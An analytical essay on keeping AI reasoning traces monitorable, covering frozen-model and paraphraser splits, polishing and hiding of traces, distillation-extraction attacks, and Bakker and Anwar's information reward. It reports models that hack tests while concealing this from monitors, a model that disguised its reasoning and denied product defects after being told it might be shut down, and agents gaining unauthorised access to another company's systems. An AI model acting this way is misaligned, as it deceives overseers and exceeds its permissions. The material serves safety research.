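Two other proposals in *A Concrete Roadmap* use a frozen model in a different way. In Incremental Steering, suggested by Biddulph, a learning model starts the trace and a frozen one takes over at a random point. The developer updates the learning model only on the last step it wrote before the handover. The learning model gets no reward for using a code that the frozen model can't read. In the discussion with Demski, a supporter of this idea guessed that ordinary text would be the best way to convey more than 99% of the useful information. Demski was less sure, because language models may react to strange inputs in ways that the learning model could learn to exploit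 during training. He thought researchers could check this by experiment.

The other proposal, Trusted KV Caching, runs a frozen copy alongside the trained model and replaces the trained model's stored states with the copy's. When generating later tokens, the trained model can then use only the frozen copy's representation of the earlier text. Like a paraphraser, this discourages private codes, but the same weights still produce both the trace and the answer.

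### What the split would cost

Two copies of a model the size of the larger gpt-oss would have 234 billion weights and take up 234 gigabytes at one byte per weight, compared with 117 gigabytes for one copy. Using the smaller gpt-oss as the responder would add only 18% to the size of one copy. Two adapters, each 1% of the size of the main network, would add about 2 gigabytes.

The delay from using a separate responder depends mostly on how much it has to read. With a question of 1,000 tokens, a trace of 20,000 and an answer of 500, a single model needs about 205 seconds on hardware that generates 100 tokens a second and processes 5,000 input tokens a second. A separate responder has to read the question and the trace first, which adds about 4 seconds, or 2%. A paraphraser that waits for the whole trace and rewrites it at full length adds another 200 seconds, nearly doubling the total, though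 it could save much of that time by rewriting finished passages while the reasoner continues.

The slowdown could be greater for agents that take many short turns. If each turn takes 3 seconds and the history is 50,000 tokens long, a responder that rereads everything adds 10 seconds per turn. It can avoid this by keeping its own stored states between turns, which takes more memory. Training also requires more computation. With two models of the same size and the token counts above, each update needs roughly twice as much, because both models have to process the long trace.

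The loss of quality is harder to estimate. When a single model writes the answer, it can use the states it stored while writing the trace, which may contain results it never wrote down. A separate responder has only the text of the trace. If the reasoner gets the right result 80% of the time and the responder misreports 2% of those results, accuracy falls to 78.4%. The loss should be small when the trace ends with a number that the responder only has to copy. It could be much larger for a long program, since the trace is unlikely to contain every line.

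If a capable responder reads the same traces and does much worse than the original model, the original was probably using something that isn't in the text. *A Concrete Roadmap* suggests a similar check, training without a paraphraser and adding one at deployment. If performance holds up, that is some evidence against encoded reasoning.

Freezing the reasoner would limit improvement most on tasks it hasn't learned yet. A developer who trained only the responder would miss most of a gain like the one Yu and colleagues' small model made on the hardest competition problems. The loss would be smaller if the reasoner had already been trained extensively.

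These figures are illustrative because little evidence has been published on the full design. In October 2025, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* listed Mind + Mask + Paraphraser as only partially demonstrated and noted that few techniques of this kind had been tested empirically. It said that using several models requires extra training compute and slows improvement in whatever parts stay frozen, but it did not quantify either effect.

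In his comment on Demski's post, Kokotajlo ranked models with long traces and a safeguard, such as the split or a paraphraser, as safer but less capable than models with long traces alone. He ranked models that reason without using text as the least safe and the most capable. He predicted that companies would move towards the more capable models and find reasons to believe that everything was fine.

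## Pressure to make visible reasoning presentable

Using separate models for reasoning and answering would let a developer polish the answers without polishing the reasoning. A company that uses one model for both and shows customers the model's reasoning has a motive to polish the reasoning as well as the answers.

Raw reasoning is awkward to show users. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed two languages in its traces, and gpt-oss's traces can include content that OpenAI's policies forbid in answers. A trace may contain rude remarks about the user, an operator's confidential instructions, or dangerous details that the answer withholds. It may also be much longer than the answer.

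Even rare alarming passages become a problem at scale. If a model writes something alarming in one trace out of 100,000, a company with a million conversations a day shows ten such passages daily. The easiest remedy is to penalise them in training, but this would also penalise lines like "Let's hack", which a monitor looks for.

Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show users reasoning traces so that they could report problems. They made no recommendation, because showing the traces could create strong pressure to supervise the reasoning until it "looks safe" and carries no legal or reputational risk.

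### How DeepSeek tidied R1's reasoning

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so it couldn't hide the traces. Its 2025 paper describes several steps to make them readable, some of which used no reward. Before the main reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. It called this a product decision, since users found first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek acknowledged that this style could lead users to trust the model more than they should. When it later collected R1's own outputs for another round of fine-tuning, it discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

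DeepSeek rewarded language consistency by adding the share of a trace's words in the target language directly to the other rewards. A trace with 30% of its words in the wrong language therefore lost as much reward as one that lowered the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points.

For general prompts, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone but scored safety on the whole response, because harmful content could appear in the reasoning or the summary. The final stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the last 400, because longer training on those rewards risked reward hacking.

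These rewards probably differ in how much they threaten monitoring. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a framework for telling harmful cases from harmless ones. It splits the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning trace, and classifies the two as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. They conflict when the reasoning that earns the output reward lowers the trace reward, because training then rewards the model for hiding that reasoning.

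On this scheme, the language reward is close to orthogonal, because a model can usually express the same thought in a single language. The small loss of performance that came with this reward suggests that it can't always do so. The safety reward is more worrying. A model may need to spell out how a request could cause harm to refuse it well, and a grader that penalises dangerous text in the trace could discourage that. It could also discourage a model from stating a bad intention that another reward favours.

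### Hiding and summarising

OpenAI avoided this problem by hiding the trace when it released o1 in September 2024. In its announcement, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. To keep the trace useful for monitoring, OpenAI had chosen not to train it to follow policy, and it didn't want to show customers text that might break policy. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

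A separate model that summarises the reasoning for readers can translate it, shorten it and leave out insults without changing the weights that produce it. Developers still have a reason to reward brevity in the reasoning itself, because long reasoning uses their computing time and costs customers money whether or not anyone reads it.

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw thinking visible, explaining that this could help users trust the answers and help researchers notice deception. It warned that the thinking could sound detached and contain wrong or half-formed ideas, because it hadn't applied its usual character training to it. It also warned that people could study the reasoning to get around the model's safeguards, and that a model that learned its thoughts were visible might learn to hide some of them. Three months later, with Claude 4, Anthropic began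 using a smaller model to summarise the longest traces, which it estimated were about 5% of the total.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that a company can display reasoning without giving it the same personality training as the answers. The display was a brief experiment, however, and Anthropic did not promise to show raw reasoning in later models.

By late 2026, commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually showed summaries of their reasoning. The stated policies on scoring are also similar. Bakker and Anwar write that frontier reinforcement learning avoids direct pressure on the style or content of traces, citing OpenAI research and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes departed from their policies by accidentally letting graders read some traces. The report that Cheng quotes shows that Google has tried training both with and without reward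 signals that had access to the reasoning, but the quoted passage contains no commitment about future models.

OpenAI has another reason to keep to its policy. In November 2026, it called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It has relied partly on reading traces to achieve monitorability.

### Keeping the trace from rivals

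The commercial reason for hiding traces has grown stronger since o1. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, and the trained model learns much more from a full trace than from a bare answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes traces as a prime target for developers who copy a model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

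OpenAI gives outside developers an encrypted copy of a model's reasoning, which they send back so that the model can continue from it. A campaign to extract this reasoning began in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators got around the encryption without breaking it. They moved encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and got a model to write it out in readable form, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) explains. More than 4,000 accounts made 16,000 such attempts over two days. OpenAI judged that people connected with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign.

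OpenAI described its response on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and uses classifiers to look for such requests and for reasoning that leaks into answers or tool calls. The interface also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. OpenAI tested these measures with automated attackers that changed tactics in response to what they saw. Attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, as webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) also reports. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed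 to the drop.

OpenAI also measured what a rival would gain. It used an Astra-class teacher to produce reasoning on programming and defensive security tasks, then trained two copies of the same student. One learned from the full traces and the other from the summaries that users can see. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning on correct answers. 日本時事新聞 gives these scores on two security tests, with the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens:

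| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, however, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, scoring 18.0% compared with 13.6%.

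Reinforcement learning shrank the gap from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro, but the gap grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench. More reinforcement learning might close the gap further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that simple attacks using data from current commercial interfaces could improve a student model's reasoning as much as extracting the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it leaks enough to reconstruct an approximate trace, which a good summary might well do.

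Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to 日本時事新聞, the company put the share of legitimate requests blocked below 0.1%, while OpenAI's document gives no such figure.

The defences may also affect the reasoning. OpenAI now trains its models not to reveal their reasoning in answers. This training applies to answers, but the same weights produce the reasoning, so a model that becomes more guarded in its answers could become more guarded in its reasoning too. The training might instead teach the model to separate the two more clearly, which would reduce spillover. OpenAI's extraction figures don't measure either effect.

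### The record that users and courts lose

Hiding a model's reasoning from rivals also hides it from users. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for these tokens and need them in order to follow what an autonomous system has done. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and without it a customer may not notice until the agent has, for example, deleted something.

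Legitimate developers are affected too. If their software shortens a tool's output or replaces earlier messages with a summary, OpenAI's new models discard the reasoning that came after the change. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends that developers add to the history without rewriting it, or use OpenAI's tool for shortening conversations.

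Courts may need the record for a different reason. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. It points to a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If a company sued over damage like this, the logs would show what the agent did, but the reasoning might show whether it misread its instructions or knowingly broke them.

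A developer may keep a reasoning trace that it hides from users. A court could order the developer to produce it, though the injured party would first have to know that it existed. The hidden trace might even be better evidence than a public trace from a model that the developer had trained to make its reasoning look respectable.

The prospect of a lawsuit also gives developers a motive to polish a model's reasoning. If lawyers can obtain that reasoning, an incriminating sentence is a liability even when no customer sees it. Hiding reasoning from the public is therefore most effective at preventing polishing when the developer is also willing to keep potentially damaging records.

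### Leave the trace alone, or train it to inform

Many researchers would respond by never basing any reward on the trace. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a good understanding of which kinds and amounts of pressure were safe. Given that uncertainty, a simple prohibition is useful because staff can remember it and an engineer can test it by altering a trace and checking that the reward stays the same. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* is similarly cautious, describing today's mostly readable reasoning as a "happy accident" that developers could lose through careless training.

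Even when the trace is unscored, training still changes it, both by selecting for traces that lead to good answers and through the weights that the trace and the answer share. Neither effect tends to preserve information that only a monitor needs. Bakker and Anwar compare the trace to internal representations that a network learns for one task and a researcher then reuses for another. Training makes the trace useful for producing good answers, but its usefulness for predicting bad behaviour is partly luck, so they think developers should train for that as well.

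Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could make models substantially safer, and that a firm commitment to protect reasoning traces in their present form might prevent that improvement. If supervision greatly improved a model's alignment and made it only slightly harder to monitor, a developer could reasonably accept the tradeoff.

### A reward for informative reasoning

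Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, rewards a trace for being informative about the output that follows it. The model writes several traces for the same prompt, each with its own output. The method then calculates how probable each output would have been after every one of those traces. The reward for a trace is

reward = log(P(output | its own trace) ÷ average P(output | trace) over the group) ÷ output length

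Suppose there are four traces and a one-token output. The output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because its own trace would be no more useful for predicting it than the others.

Averaged over many samples, this estimates the mutual information between the trace and the output, given the prompt. Bakker and Anwar cap the reward for the most informative quarter of traces in each group, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also penalise changes in P(output | prompt and trace), which describes how the model turns a given trace into an output. This discourages the model from raising its reward by inventing a private code, such as giving "lantern" a new meaning.

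The information reward applies only to trace tokens, and the penalty applies only to output tokens. Both still change the same weights, so the separation isn't complete.

Training can improve monitoring in two ways. In "revelation", the model behaves as before but writes down what it is doing. In "replacement", it shifts towards different reasoning that leads to different behaviour.

### Results on three damaged models

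Bakker and Anwar first trained gpt-oss-120b to shorten its reasoning. A language model gave each trace a single score from 0 to 4 for how readable it was and how much of the necessary reasoning it contained. On a set of difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 steps. Training with the information reward recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. A reward for longer traces performed comparably in this experiment, so some of the benefit may come from writing more.

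The second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests while hiding from a monitor that they didn't really work. Hidden tests identified these hacks. Here the results were more distinctive:

| Training | Programs that hack | Programs that work | Hacks the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
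| Information reward with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward without penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the full method, the share of all programs that were undetected hacks fell from about 85% to 17%. Most of the drop came from the model hacking less overall, because it wrote more traces of the kind it had already turned into working code. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining hacks.

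The third model was a customer-support version of gpt-oss-120b. It had been trained on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then said that a monitor was reading its reasoning and that it might be shut down. The documents didn't show it how to disguise its reasoning, but it learned to do so. After 700 steps with the information reward, it denied defects in 25% of relevant cases, down from 56%, and the monitor caught 93% of those denials, up from 40%. The denial rate was still far higher than before any of this training, when it was less than 1%.

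Bakker and Anwar also applied the method to models they hadn't deliberately damaged. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests, and monitors became better at predicting from partial traces whether its answers would be unsafe. One monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75% on HarmBench and by about 5 points on the other two sets. The traces became shorter, so extra length can't explain the gains. The evidence that undamaged models relied more on their reasoning after training was weaker, because the error ranges before and after overlapped.

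### Whether this teaches appearance

The main objection to rewarding reasoning is that any such reward may teach a model to make its reasoning look good. OpenAI's "bad thoughts" experiment is the precedent, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* gives the same warning. A model that learned to write candid-looking traces would be worse than one whose traces were obviously poor, because people would trust it more.

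Bakker and Anwar reply that their objective uses neither labels nor a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. The reward also involves no judgement about whether the reasoning looks good. A confession and a bland plan can receive the same reward if they are equally informative about the output. This stage doesn't reward completing the task either, so a hack brings no reward that candid reasoning would put at risk.

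Some of the researchers' checks support the reply. A model could have earned the reward by copying its answer into the trace, but monitoring worked almost as well when the researchers deleted such copies. Before training, the damaged programming model often described a general solution and then wrote code that only recognised the test cases. Afterwards, its traces more often described what the program did. On the science questions, the researchers found no meaningful rise in trace controllability after accounting for length.

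The reward still measures how informative a trace is rather than how candid it is. If a model cheats in the same way every time on some prompt, stating its plan to cheat doesn't help distinguish one output from another, so the trace gets no reward for including it. A trace can also get a high reward for determining details of the output that don't matter for monitoring. Because the model calculates how informative each trace is, reasoning that only it can follow may score well. The penalty discourages new codes, but it doesn't make existing ones readable.

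Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning, and they call for tests of whether the gains survive further training and deliberate evasion. The test of further training matters most if a developer follows this method with another round of reinforcement learning, because rewards for completing tasks could again favour leaving something out.

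A developer who adopts the method also loses the simplest check on its training. When no reward is allowed to use the reasoning trace, engineers can edit a trace and treat any change in reward as a fault. Once one reward is meant to use the trace, they have to work out which reward changed and whether it changed for the intended reason. Training for informativeness in a separate stage, and still keeping the reasoning out of every other reward, would preserve most of that check.
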